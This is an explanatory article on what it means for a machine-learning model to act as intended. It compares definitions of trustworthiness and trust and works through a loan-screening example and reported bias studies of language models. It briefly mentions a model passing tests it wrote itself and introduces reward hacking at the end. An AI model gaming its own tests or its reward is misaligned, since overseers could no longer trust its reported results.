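# Trustworthiness of machine-learning models: whether a model acts as intended, and how to measure it

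## What does it mean for a model to act as intended?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that someone wrote out. Banks use such models to score borrowers, courts use them to predict who will reoffend, and millions of people use them to write text and look things up. Anyone who relies on a model has reason to ask how far they can count on it, which researchers usually call the model's trustworthiness.

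An influential definition comes from explainable AI, which is research into making models understandable to people. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019; published in *Information Fusion* in 2020), a survey of about 400 works, tentatively defines trustworthiness as confidence about whether a model "will act as intended when facing a given problem". *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data* (Rojat, Puget and colleagues, 2021) uses the same wording, but two people worked on both surveys, so the repetition is weaker evidence of agreement in the field than it looks. Rival definitions differ over whether trustworthiness belongs to the model or to the person judging it. It is more useful to treat it as a property of the model, namely how far people can count on it to act as intended in stated conditions.

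Barredo Arrieta and colleagues add three qualifications. A trustworthy model need not be explainable, because an engineer may have good grounds, after years of results, for relying on a model whose workings nobody understands. Inducing trust also doesn't make a model explainable, since a polished interface might induce trust too. Finally, trustworthiness is not easy to quantify.

They add that trustworthiness "should most certainly" be a property of any explainable model. This is a reasonable goal, but it seems wrong as a description of explainable models. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) discusses the credit scores of the American company FICO, which chose a simple statistical formula partly because people can interpret it. The formula weighs facts such as the borrower's debt ratio and number of late payments. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher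 credit limits from time to time while spending the same amount. Their score then goes up even though their ability to repay has not changed, and being able to read the formula does not prevent this.

### Written programs and fitted models

For ordinary software, "as intended" has a fairly settled meaning. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) defines a specification as a description of a system's expected behaviour, inputs and outputs, and uses "works as intended" to mean that the system meets its specification. To build a program that sorts numbers, for example, a developer starts from the description "return the numbers in ascending order", writes the instructions, and checks the output on a list such as 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9. If the output is wrong, the developer can trace the fault to one component, then one function, then a few lines.

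Stoica and colleagues concede that most software specifications are partly ambiguous and that most tests leave some paths through a program unchecked. Complete formal specifications exist mainly where failure would have severe consequences, as in chip design or reactor control. Still, somebody wrote the instructions in a conventional program for a purpose, and a reader can compare the instructions with that purpose.

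A learned model has no such instructions to compare. It is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers that turns an input (a loan application, say) into an output (a score, a decision, a paragraph). During training, an algorithm runs the model on examples, measures its mistakes, and adjusts the numbers to reduce those mistakes. In the deep learning behind today's general-purpose systems, training also discovers the features that the model relies on, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). People choose the examples and the measure of error, but not the resulting rule.

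A model can work in ways its developers don't expect. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies inside Claude models as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". The researchers set out to show that Claude does not plan ahead when it writes rhyming verse, but found that it picks candidate rhyme words before it starts a line. Planning a rhyme is harmless, but the developers had guessed wrong about their own model and needed an experiment to find out.

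Training usually minimises prediction error, but the model's intended purpose may be something else. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients as lower risk if they also had asthma. The training had worked properly, since asthmatic patients in the hospital data did die less often, but this was because doctors treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients would have received less of the treatment that explained their low death rate.

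So developers have to find out what a model does, usually with a test set, which is a group of examples they keep out of training. As Lipton notes, they typically split the examples at random, so that the training and test cases come from the same distribution. A distribution is the set of cases a model may receive, or of outputs it may give, together with how often each occurs. If nine in ten of a bank's applicants have salaried jobs, roughly nine in ten of the test cases will too, and the test score will be a poor measure of how the model performs on the self-employed. The pneumonia model would have passed such a test, since the asthmatic patients in the test set had received the same aggressive treatment as those in the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that test results before release do not reliably predict performance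 in the real world.

Another tool is an explanation, which is information about how a model reached an output. It may come from the model itself or from a separate method. For a declined loan, it might list the facts that most affected the decision. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say explainability depends on the audience, because details that make a model clear to a data scientist may not help the applicant understand it.

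### A loan-screening model

Imagine a bank that trains a model on its past loans and wants to use it to screen new applications. The bank has three intentions:

- approve applicants who are likely to repay;
- do not let ethnicity affect the decision;
- refer uncertain cases to a person.

None of these requirements follows from the others. For example, a lending model that declined every applicant would treat all ethnic groups alike but would be useless. A model that referred every applicant to the bank's staff would never make a bad loan, but it would save the staff no work.

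Suppose the bank tests an early version of the model, which can only approve or decline loans, on 1,000 past borrowers. The bank knows which of them repaid. Suppose also that in each ethnic group, majority and minority, 80% of borrowers repaid.

| | Majority group | Minority group | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers in the test | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Repaid | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Repaid, but the model declined them | 16 | 40 | 56 |
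| Did not repay, but the model approved them | 19 | 5 | 24 |
| Model right | 765 | 155 | 920 |

The model is right about 92% of the borrowers, but among those who repaid, it declined one in forty from the majority group and one in four from the minority group. Approving everyone would have been right 80% of the time, so the model has learned something about repayment, and a manager who cares only about bad loans might be satisfied. Lipton warns, however, that conventional measures such as accuracy offer little assurance that a model does not discriminate by race.

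The gap is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that ethnicity affects the model's decisions. Minority applicants might have shorter credit histories, and the model might be responding to those. Whether the bank would accept that explanation depends on what it meant by "affect". A more direct check is to submit the same application twice, changing only a detail related to ethnicity, and see whether the decision changes.

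For uncertain cases, the bank could follow Rojat and colleagues, who suggest a confidence threshold below which a model makes no decision. Suppose the model refers an application to a loan officer whenever it estimates a 40% to 60% chance of repayment. Sixty of the 1,000 applications fall in that band, and the early version was wrong about five of them, so the loan officer sees only five of its 80 mistakes. The other 75 go through with confident scores. The model has followed the written rule but hasn't done what the bank wanted, which was to have a person judge the cases the model would get wrong.

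Lipton argues that a model's overall accuracy may not be enough for people, who may also want to know which cases it gets right. Handing loan decisions to a model makes them no worse on average if the model errs only where a loan officer would err too. But if it errs on applications that the officer would judge correctly, there may always be an advantage in keeping the officer.

To say whether the model acts as intended, the bank therefore has to specify in which respect, for which cases and how often. "The model declined 25% of the minority borrowers who repaid" is specific enough to check and dispute, unlike "the model acts as intended". The 25% figure is based on only 160 people, so chance alone could move it by several points. The definition's phrase "when facing a given problem" partly specifies the cases but leaves the respect and the frequency open. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also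 list fairness and confidence as goals of explainable AI, separate from trustworthiness. But this bank intends its model to treat people fairly and to be cautious in doubtful cases, so a model that didn't would be less trustworthy by the same definition.

Even within a single application, we need to ask how often a model acts as intended. A language model (a model that takes in text and produces text) may answer the same request differently on two occasions, unlike a sorting program, which returns the same list every time. Stoica and colleagues point out that a specification can still be precise about a system with random outputs. It can state a rate, which must then be checked with statistics, such as a confidence interval, because one correct run would prove little.

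### The same check on real language models

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, ran the paired check on real mortgage applications. They built 8,373 pairs from 2023 records that American lenders had filed under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. One version of each application kept the actual neighbourhood, which was majority-Black, majority-Hispanic or at least 30% Asian. The other moved the applicant to a mostly White neighbourhood with a similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's income, debts and loan stayed the same. The text gave the neighbourhood's share of minority residents but not the applicant's race. Four small open language models then approved or denied each version.

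Three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood version of an application significantly more often. The widest gap was in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications when the applicants were placed in Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34.0% when the same applicants were placed in White ones. Averaged over all the states and groups, the gap was 12.0 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 4.1 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.6 for Mistral-7B.

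The researchers also stated the intention explicitly, telling the models to decide on financial characteristics alone and disregard the neighbourhood's demographics. This cut Llama-3.1-8B's average gap to 5.6 points and raised Qwen2.5-7B's slightly, to 4.6. Casting the model as a fair-lending examiner, with a warning that demographic influence would be illegal, widened Llama-3.1-8B's gap to 14.1. A programmer can make a conventional program ignore a field by removing it from the calculation, but an instruction to a language model is another input whose effect has to be measured.

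Mistral-7B denied the minority and White versions of applications at nearly equal rates, so a bank that looked only at decisions would probably have passed it. But the models also had to choose reasons from a standard list. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, when Mistral-7B denied both versions of an application, it cited "Other" for 51.3% of the minority versions and 7.7% of the White ones. "Other" doesn't tell applicants what to fix or contest, as "insufficient cash" would. Whether Mistral-7B acted as intended depends on whether the bank counts the reasons as part of the model's behaviour.

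These figures may overstate the effect of the neighbourhood, as Agarwal and colleagues accept, because the applications contained no credit scores or savings and the models had little other information to use. They also put every request in one fixed format that differed from the models' own, which could have weakened the anti-bias instructions in particular. Larger models, which lenders are more likely to use, may behave differently. The experiment is relevant to the bank's wish to keep ethnicity out of its decisions, but it cannot show whether any of the four models would pick good borrowers, because the real lenders had turned down every application in the sample and nobody knows which applicants would have repaid.

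## How is trustworthiness defined, and how does it differ from trust?

The early version of the bank's loan model was right about 92% of borrowers but declined a quarter of the minority borrowers who repaid. Whether it was trustworthy depends on the definition. Researchers, engineers and standards bodies use several, and some describe the person judging the model more than the model itself.

### Confidence

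Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define trustworthiness as confidence that a model will act as intended. Eight years earlier, the software-quality standard *Systems and software engineering* (2011) had defined trust in almost the same words, as how far a user or other interested party "has confidence that a product or system will behave as intended". Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023) quote this definition in *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*. The standard is a joint publication of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC).

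That standard contains two models of quality. One covers properties of the software, and the other, "quality in use", covers what happens when people use it in a particular setting. Trust comes under quality in use, as part of user satisfaction, according to *Modeling Trust in the Mobile User Experience System*, a paper on phone apps. The standard therefore treats this confidence as a fact about users, while Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use it to define a quality they want models to have.

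ISO and IEC have since used "trustworthiness" to mean both a property of a system and people's confidence in it. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary for information technology, defines it as an "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". arc42's *ISO/IEC TR 24028:2020*, a summary by a software-architecture project, gives the same definition for an earlier ISO/IEC report on AI. But in 2023 the two bodies replaced the old quality-in-use model, and according to arc42's *ISO/IEC 25019*, the new one lists trustworthiness as how far users or stakeholders "have confidence that their expectations are met".

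Suppose a presentation by the model's developer makes the bank manager more confident in the model. If trustworthiness is the manager's confidence, the presentation has made the model more trustworthy, even though the model will decide every application exactly as before.

One could defend the definition by reading "confidence" as the confidence that the evidence justifies. This solves the problem with the presentation, but it still makes trustworthiness depend on what people know. When the bank discovers how many creditworthy minority borrowers the model declined, justified confidence falls even though the model has not changed. It is simpler to say that the model was never trustworthy in this respect and that the bank has only now found out.

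Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, define trustworthiness as "the ability of the system to be trusted by the user". By this definition, a system could be trustworthy simply because its users are gullible, even though the definition is worded as a property of the system.

Researchers disagree about how trustworthiness relates to explainable AI. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, a manifesto of 27 open problems, Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023) found that some sources call trustworthiness a main goal of explainable AI, while others call explainable AI a part of trustworthiness. Still others claim that explanations change people's belief in a system's trustworthiness. Longo and colleagues argue that researchers can't settle the relationship without first saying what each term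 describes.

Defining the terms consistently resolves some of the conflict. An explanation that changes what someone believes about a model changes their trust in it, whether or not the model itself changes. But there is still a substantive disagreement about whether explainability is part of trustworthiness. If it is, an unexplained model can't be called fully trustworthy, however well it performs, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues would disagree with that conclusion.

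### Good reasons and familiar cases

de Bie, Lucic and Haned (2021), in *To Trust or Not to Trust a Regressor*, note that research on explainable AI lacks a clear definition of trustworthiness. They do find an implicit one, which they trace to a 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues: a model is trustworthy if its predictions rest on factors that experts in the field accept. It should not rest on spurious correlations, which are patterns that happen to hold in the data without any real connection to the outcome.

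This test can catch a failure that accuracy doesn't reveal. Longo and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises pictures of horses by a copyright watermark that often appears on them. It can do well on a test set where the horse pictures have the watermark, but anyone who learns how it works will stop relying on it.

The bank's credit experts would probably let the loan model consider the length of an applicant's credit history, but not the applicant's ethnicity. If the model declined minority borrowers because their histories were shorter, it would pass this test and still turn away a quarter of those who repaid. A model can also use an accepted factor in the wrong way. Doctors would agree that asthma matters to a pneumonia patient's risk, but the pneumonia model treated it as a sign of lower risk.

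De Bie and colleagues use a different definition, from a 2018 paper by Jiang and colleagues, which applies to single predictions. A prediction is trustworthy if it is reasonable given the training data, meaning that similar past cases had outcomes like the one predicted. They distinguish this from correctness, which nobody can check until the outcome is known. Anyone with the training data can check trustworthiness before then.

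In one of their examples, a model's sales prediction for a new shop was close to the sales of the most similar shops in the training data, but the new shop was much larger and spent more on advertising. Their method scored the prediction 0.091 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they suggest that someone who knew the business would expect higher sales than the model predicted. Low scores tend to go with large errors. Across 13 datasets and nine models, the correlation between score and error size averaged −0.56, where −1 would be a perfect inverse correlation.

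This definition could help the bank with its third intention, to refer uncertain cases to a person. A self-employed applicant unlike anyone in the training data would get a low score even if the model was confident about them. However, a prediction that fits past cases well can still be wrong if those cases are misleading. The pneumonia model's low risk estimates for asthmatic patients fitted the hospital's data very well, so they would count as trustworthy.

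### Lists of properties

Standards bodies and governments often list several properties instead of choosing one criterion. The best-known American list comes from the AI risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). As Longo and colleagues report it, a trustworthy system has seven characteristics:

- it does its task properly and dependably;
- it does not endanger people;
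- it withstands attacks and recovers from setbacks;
- information about it is available, and someone answers for it;
- people can understand how it works and what its outputs mean;
- it protects personal information;
- it is fair, and someone keeps harmful bias in check.

For the loan model, this list covers risks that an accuracy test doesn't measure, such as outsiders extracting borrowers' records from the model or fraudsters learning to get past it. The early version would probably fail on fairness. But the list doesn't specify how small the gap between ethnic groups has to be, or what the bank should do with a model that has six of the seven characteristics.

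The lists also differ. ISO/IEC gives 15 example characteristics, including usability and authenticity but not fairness or explainability. A European Union expert group's seven requirements include societal and environmental well-being. NIST's own 2019 plan had nine characteristics, according to Mattioli and colleagues.

Mattioli and colleagues, who work on safety-critical systems, want to turn such a list into an overall assessment. They argue that trustworthiness cannot be measured in the strict sense because, unlike length, it has no reference quantity to compare it with. But an assessor can score each attribute from 0 to 1 and combine the scores, most simply with a weighted sum whose weights reflect what a stakeholder considers important.

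Suppose the early loan model scores 0.92 for accuracy and 0.40 for fairness, and a replacement scores 0.85 and 0.80. If a manager puts 90% of the weight on accuracy, the early model scores 0.868 overall and the replacement 0.845. With equal weights, the early model scores 0.66 and the replacement 0.825. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on the manager's priorities, even though the models themselves haven't changed.

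A weighted sum also lets accuracy make up for discrimination, but the bank wanted a model that was accurate and didn't discriminate. Mattioli and colleagues object that a weighted sum treats the criteria as independent when they often interact. They recommend formulas that allow for interactions, but they had not finished this part of the method.

### What practitioners mean by it

In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners about generative AI (models that produce content such as text or code). The practitioners worked in fields including telecoms, defence, aviation and banking. Bosch and colleagues report that the interviewees agreed that a trustworthy system does its job, does it consistently, and does nothing else.

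An architect of defence surveillance systems, for example, wanted a system to give the same result when asked the same question twice, and to change its output only slightly when the input changed slightly. The architect also wanted to be sure that the system did nothing extra, "like talking to some secret server somewhere".

"Acts as intended" arguably already includes acting consistently and doing nothing unwanted besides the task, but these requirements are easy to forget when a test scores each answer only once. A language model that reads loan applications, searches the bank's files and emails applicants has far more opportunity to do something unwanted than a model that can only approve or decline a loan.

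Taken literally, though, the architect's wish about small changes is too strict for a model that makes decisions. If the bank refers applicants with an estimated 40% to 60% chance of repayment to a loan officer, an applicant whose estimate rises from 59.9% to 60.1% gets an automatic decision instead of a human one. The bank can only ask that the estimate change gradually.

The agreement may also be looser than Bosch and colleagues suggest. Some interviewees added privacy, legal compliance or human oversight to their definitions. One said "I don't trust AI at all" and looked for trustworthiness in the checks around the model. The researchers recruited partly through their own professional networks and don't present the sample as statistically representative. Still, people from very different industries described trustworthiness as something close to acting as intended, and most of them defined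 it by what the system does rather than how anyone feels about it.

### Trust as accepting a risk

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) separates a model's trustworthiness from a person's trust in it more carefully than any of the definitions above. It adapts to AI a common definition of trust between people, in which A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's best interest and accepts being vulnerable to what B does.

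Trust requires risk, which means the person must think that an outcome they consider bad is possible but not certain. A loan officer who uses the model's scores risks approving someone who later defaults. An applicant risks being denied a loan they deserve, or paying too much for it. If nothing depends on the model's answer, or the person already knows the answer, trust isn't involved.

This rules out many research datasets. Jacovi and colleagues judged that only two or three of the seven datasets in ERASER, a benchmark for explainable language models, involved tasks laborious enough for people to need a model's help and serious enough for a mistake to matter.

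Trusting a model also means trusting it to do something in particular. Jacovi and colleagues call this the contract, an idea they take from the philosophers Hawley and Tallant. A contract may be explicit, like a written promise about error rates, or implicit, like what any customer would assume. It also includes the context. In an example they quote from the researcher Robert Hoffman, a person might trust a word processor with short documents but expect it to crash on long ones full of images. Jacovi and colleagues want developers to state which contracts a model fulfills, because users may otherwise assume one the developers never had in mind.

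They define the remaining terms for a person H, a model M and a contract C:

- M is trustworthy to C if it is capable of maintaining C.
- H trusts M to keep C if H believes that M is trustworthy to C and accepts being vulnerable to what M does.
- H distrusts M if H believes that M is not trustworthy to C and, for that reason, does not accept being vulnerable.
- H's trust is warranted if M's trustworthiness to C causes it.

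On this account, the bank's three intentions are three contracts, and the model needs a separate verdict on each. The early version may be trustworthy to "be right about nine in ten borrowers like those in the test", but it is not trustworthy to "decline creditworthy borrowers equally often in every ethnic group". The bank will have to weigh these two verdicts against each other when it decides whether to use the model, but not to determine whether the model meets either contract.

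A model can be trustworthy in this sense without anyone taking a risk. For example, an auditor who will never apply for a loan can still check whether the model satisfies a contract.

Distrust is the belief that a model will get something wrong, which is more than a lack of trust. Someone who has never heard of the loan model neither trusts nor distrusts it. A loan officer who distrusts it on self-employed applicants assesses them without it. Jacovi and colleagues consider this kind of distrust useful if the model really is weak on those applicants, because it lets people use an imperfect model for the things it does well.

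Under these definitions, people can use a model without trusting it. An employee under orders to follow the model's scores bears some of the risk of a bad loan but need not believe the scores. Acting on a model's output is called reliance, and others can observe it even when they can't observe trust. Jacovi and colleagues instead use "reliance" for depending on something, such as a stool, without attributing intentions to it, and reserve "trust" for AI that users think of as having intentions. This restriction seems unnecessary, since a loan officer who regards the model as just a formula can hold the same belief about it and accept the same risk.

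Being capable of keeping a promise isn't enough to make a person trustworthy, because the person may not intend to keep it. Jacovi and colleagues drop the requirement of intent for AI, arguing that a model has no real intent and that its capabilities are well defined. The second claim is hard to accept for a general-purpose language model, which may do something under one instruction and not under another. For example, the gap in Llama-3.1-8B's mortgage decisions shrank or grew depending on which anti-bias instruction Agarwal and colleagues used. So it is better to ask how far people can count on a model to keep a contract in stated conditions than to ask whether it is capable of keeping one.

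### Warranted trust

People can trust a model that isn't trustworthy or fail to trust one that is. Jacovi and colleagues propose a causal test for whether trust has the right source. A person's trust is warranted if changing the model's ability to keep the contract would change that trust, and unwarranted otherwise.

The main example is a polished interface. Developers with large budgets tend to build both better models and better-looking interfaces, so a good interface is evidence of a good model. But users who trust the model because of its interface would go on trusting it if someone secretly made its predictions worse, whereas trust based on the quality of its predictions would fall.

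Under the causal test, the users' trust is still unwarranted even if the model behind the polished interface is excellent and never fails. According to Jacovi and colleagues, sociologists judge trust between people differently and consider it justified if the other person did not betray it.

The causal test is more useful to the bank because developers update their models. If the next version is worse but the interface looks the same, a manager whose trust was based on the interface will keep trusting the model. The bank could discover this weakness in advance by asking what the manager's trust depends on. By the sociologists' standard, the manager's trust would seem justified until the bad loans appeared.

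Jacovi and colleagues also suggest measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and then measuring their trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. The bank could try this on old applications, where mistakes would do no harm, but its loan officers would have to take the exercise as seriously as real lending. Suppose the officers follow 85% of the model's recommendations, and the bank then makes a fifth of the recommendations wrong. If the officers still follow 84%, the model's trustworthiness had little effect on their behaviour, whereas a drop to 50% would mean it had a large effect.

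One gap in the test is timing. An officer who trusts the model because of a careful yearly audit might not react to a change within a week, though the next audit would reveal it. The definition also doesn't say in which direction trust must change. If a model's answers sounded more confident as it got worse, and people trusted it more as a result, their trust would depend on its trustworthiness but move in the opposite direction. Presumably Jacovi and colleagues mean that trust should rise and fall with trustworthiness.

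Even warranted trust may be too high or too low. A manager might adjust their trust whenever the model improves or declines and still always expect too much of it. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that methods for checking whether trust is warranted are underdeveloped.

### A model that is right half the time

In an interview with Bosch and colleagues, a practitioner who leads the development of airline crew-planning software described an "8 out of 10 correct" problem, where most outputs are right but users may not be able to tell which ones are wrong. Jacovi and colleagues discuss the opposite case, a model whose errors follow a known pattern even though its accuracy is very low. It sorts cases into two classes and is right 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss, but an explanation shows users where it tends to be right.

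Suppose such a model recommends whether to approve 500 salaried and 500 self-employed applicants. Its recommendation is correct for 450 of the salaried applicants and 50 of the self-employed ones, so it is right half the time. A loan officer who knows only that overall accuracy can't make good use of the recommendations, but one who knows the accuracy for each group can follow the model for salaried applicants, do the opposite for self-employed ones, and be right 900 times out of 1,000.

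Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its correct cases from its incorrect ones, not knowing its general performance. This explains why the officer can use a model that looks worthless, but it seems too strong as a general rule. Someone who knows only that a model is right 999 times in 1,000 has good reason to trust it, even without knowing which cases it will get wrong.

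The explanation also probably didn't make this model more trustworthy, although Jacovi and colleagues suggest that explanations can do so when they describe them as a way to create a capability. By their definition, the model was already trustworthy for the contract "be right about nine in ten salaried applicants" before anyone knew it, and it still can't meet the contract "be right about most applicants". The explanation gave the officer a reason to trust the model for the first contract and distrust it for the second. Their claim is more plausible if the contract covers the model and its explanation together, for example "show the officer which recommendations to follow".

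A predictable model is not always trustworthy. In the original example, the credit-scoring model is more often correct for certain groups. If those were ethnic groups, the officer could anticipate the errors and perhaps correct them, provided the pattern held for next year's applicants. But the model would still violate the bank's second intention.

### Where warranted trust comes from

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two sources of warranted trust in a model: how it reasons (intrinsic) and how it behaves (extrinsic). A patient might trust a doctor for citing respectable studies (intrinsic) or for having a long record of correct diagnoses (extrinsic).

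Intrinsic trust requires that a person understand the model's true reasoning and that this reasoning match their prior ideas of good reasoning for the task. Suppose the loan model were a short set of yes-or-no questions about debts and late payments. An experienced loan officer could follow the questions and recognise them as sensible. A small model for a specialised medical task might be just as easy to follow, but someone with no medical knowledge could not judge whether its questions were the right ones, even with a clearer explanation.

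The word "true" matters in the first condition because an explanation can be easy to understand and still misdescribe what the model did. The second condition depends on the quality of the person's prior ideas. A loan officer who believed that people from minority neighbourhoods were bad borrowers would agree with a discriminatory model's reasoning. Jacovi and colleagues partly address this by counting a prior idea as relevant only if it helps to uphold the contract. The officer's prejudice would not count, because it would not help the model to treat people fairly, but the officer may not realise that.

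This is close to the definition that de Bie and colleagues trace to Ribeiro and colleagues, but here expert approval is a source of trust rather than the definition of trustworthiness. Jacovi and colleagues don't fully separate trust from trustworthiness, since they call a model "more trustworthy" when its visible decision process matches the user's prior ideas. By their own definition, such a match may be evidence that the model is more trustworthy but cannot cause it to be.

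Extrinsic trust, they argue, is trust in an evaluation. It also has two requirements. The model must be trustworthy, and so must the evaluation method, meaning that only a model able to keep the contract should be able to pass. They describe three kinds of evidence: an expert's opinion of the model, its record in actual use, and its results on a test set. A test set is less realistic than a record of actual use, but developers can design it around a particular contract, such as equal performance for people of different races.

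Many people trust a model partly because of their opinion of the company that made it. Jacovi and colleagues treat this as trust between people, and say that their notion of warranted trust does not apply to it. That leaves out an important case where the causal test might still be useful. If a company withdraws its models whenever they turn out to be bad, trust in the models it keeps selling depends to some extent on how good they are.

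The practitioners in the study by Bosch and colleagues mostly describe extrinsic sources. Bosch and colleagues sort their approaches into four paradigms:

- operational trust, which comes from measuring results in use;
- engineering trust, which comes from staged tests, risk analysis and a disciplined process;
- statistical trust, which comes from keeping errors within an acceptable range;
- containment-based trust, which comes from limits built around the AI.

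The engineering approach depends on repeating the tests whenever the system changes, because the earlier results apply only to the system as it was. A consultant on underwater vehicles told the researchers about engineers who gave a vehicle more autonomy without first rerunning its controlled tests. In a trial, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle, and its emergency shutdown had to stop it.

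A telecoms architect wants separate AI systems to write a program and its tests, because if one system writes both, "you test what you implemented and not what you should". In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, a model could pass its own tests without being able to keep the contract, so the evaluation would not be trustworthy.

Operational trust works best when results come back quickly. The developer of crew-planning software found AI most valuable in real-time recovery from disruptions, where feedback takes seconds, and least valuable in monthly planning, where it takes weeks. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the applicants it declined would have repaid. It therefore has to decide whether to trust its loan model before seeing results in use, relying heavily on tests with past borrowers.

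## Whose intentions count, and is following them enough?

So far we have considered only the bank's intentions for its loan model. Suppose the bank buys the model from a software company. The company (the developer) wants a product that many banks will pay for. The bank (the operator) wants profitable and lawful lending. The loan officer (the user) wants recommendations they can defend if a loan goes bad. The applicant (the person affected) wants a fair decision, and had no say in whether the bank used a model.

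These intentions can conflict. Banks pay for models that save labour, so the developer may set the model to refer as few applications as possible to the loan officer, who would like to see every doubtful one. The claim that a model acts as intended is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose intentions are meant.

Some developers rank the parties explicitly. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out "the intended behavior" of the company's language models. It gives three goals: to empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm to users or others, and to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational damage. OpenAI acknowledges that these goals can conflict.

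OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how its models should resolve conflicts between instructions. OpenAI's hard rules come first, then the instructions of developers (here, the companies that build products on the models), then those of users. The hard rules override a user's request for help making a bomb, but a user can override a default rule against abuse by asking the model to make fun of them.

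People outside the conversation give no instructions, so they have no rank. The hard rules protect them, but only from the harms that OpenAI thought to include. OpenAI doesn't want its models to decide which instructions are good for society, because training them to do so would put the company "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That worry is reasonable, but choosing the hard rules and the order of the parties already involves some moral judgement.

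### From wish to behaviour

Even when everyone wants the same thing, their intention passes through four stages on its way to the model, and part of it can be lost after each of the first three.

| Stage | Loan example | What can go missing next |
|---|---|---|
| Wish | Lend to people who will repay, whatever their ethnicity | The bank writes down only what it can easily measure |
| Written specification | "Among borrowers who repay, decline rates in any two ethnic groups differ by at most two percentage points" | The developer trains the model to predict repayment and leaves the rule out |
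| Training objective | Make as few errors as possible about which past borrowers repaid | The past borrowers differ from future applicants |
| Learned behaviour | The decisions the model makes on new applications | |

Other versions of this list leave out the written specification. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes what the designer wants, the proxy objective the designer gives the system, and what the system does. A 2018 post by researchers at the AI company DeepMind similarly distinguishes wishes, blueprint and behaviour, according to Analytics India Magazine. The written specification should be a separate stage because a company may publish a document about how its model should behave but train the model on something else.

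Statisticians have a more detailed account of the middle of this process. Broderick, Gelman and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning*, identify four places where trust in an analysis can break down:

1. turning a goal in the real world into a goal for a particular set of data;
2. turning that goal into a mathematical problem;
3. choosing an algorithm to solve the problem;
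4. writing the code that runs the algorithm.

One of their examples is a study that combined seven experiments in seven countries to assess whether microcredit, meaning small loans in developing countries, benefits people. The researchers had to decide what counted as a benefit and how to measure it, including whether a goat in rural Mexico is consumption or investment. All seven experiments measured business profits, but only five considered household consumption. A policymaker who cares about households therefore gets an answer based partly on business profits. The answer also comes from past programmes, which may have run in places unlike the one where the next programme will run.

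The mathematical step can also change the question. Economists often estimate an average effect, which can be positive even when only a few borrowers gain and others lose. If the policymaker wanted to know whether most people benefit, even a perfectly calculated average would not answer the question.

At the algorithm step, the microcredit analysts used a method that gets arbitrarily close to the right answer if it runs long enough, but there is usually no guarantee of its accuracy after any particular running time. At the code step, there may be bugs. The analysts used a well-tested software package for the main calculation, but their own data preparation could still have contained errors.

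Their other example is a forecast of the 2020 American presidential election for *The Economist*. The forecasters had far too little data to estimate how polling errors in the 50 states were related, so they had to make strong assumptions, some of which were flawed. They noticed the flaws only after publication, when certain predictions looked implausible, and had to revise the model and explain the changes publicly. The error was in the mathematical problem they had set, so better code would not have helped. Their algorithm gave them no trouble because the problem was small.

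For the bank, the first two places lie between what it wants and the training objective, and the other two lie between the objective and the learned behaviour. The list fits a conventional statistical analysis better than a large neural network. At the algorithm step, Broderick and colleagues ask whether the algorithm solves the stated problem, but a neural network can solve that problem on all the training data and still behave in any of several ways on new cases.

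### Full marks on the wrong specification

Conformity is the measured agreement between a model's behaviour and a specification. It does not show how closely the specification matches the wish. Under the bank's rule, for example, decline rates among borrowers who repay may differ by at most two percentage points. In the bank's test, 640 majority and 160 minority borrowers repaid. Suppose one new version of the model declines 16 and 4 of them, respectively, and another declines 160 and 40. Both versions conform fully because each declines the two groups at the same rate (2.5% in the first version, 25% in the second), but the first turns away 20 creditworthy people and the second turns away 200.

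The bank would probably notice this, since it also measures accuracy, and it could add a rule. But the same thing can happen with whatever the longer specification omits. The score depends only on the model's outputs and the written rules, so it would have been identical if the bank had wanted something quite different but written the same rules.

A model's conformity score can rise when only the document it is scored against has changed. When training teaches behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, OpenAI treats it as a serious bug and fixes it by adjusting either the behaviour or the document. Changing the document is sometimes right, because the model's behaviour may show that a rule was badly written. But an outsider who sees only a better score can't tell whether OpenAI changed the model or the document.

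To find out how far a specification is from what people want, someone has to ask them. For example, the bank could show its managers decisions that satisfy every rule and ask whether they are happy with them. OpenAI publishes its document partly for this reason, and has made many changes in response to public feedback.

### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization

Two named kinds of failure can occur between the specification and the behaviour. Both are easiest to describe in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries things out and receives a numerical score, called a reward, for the results.

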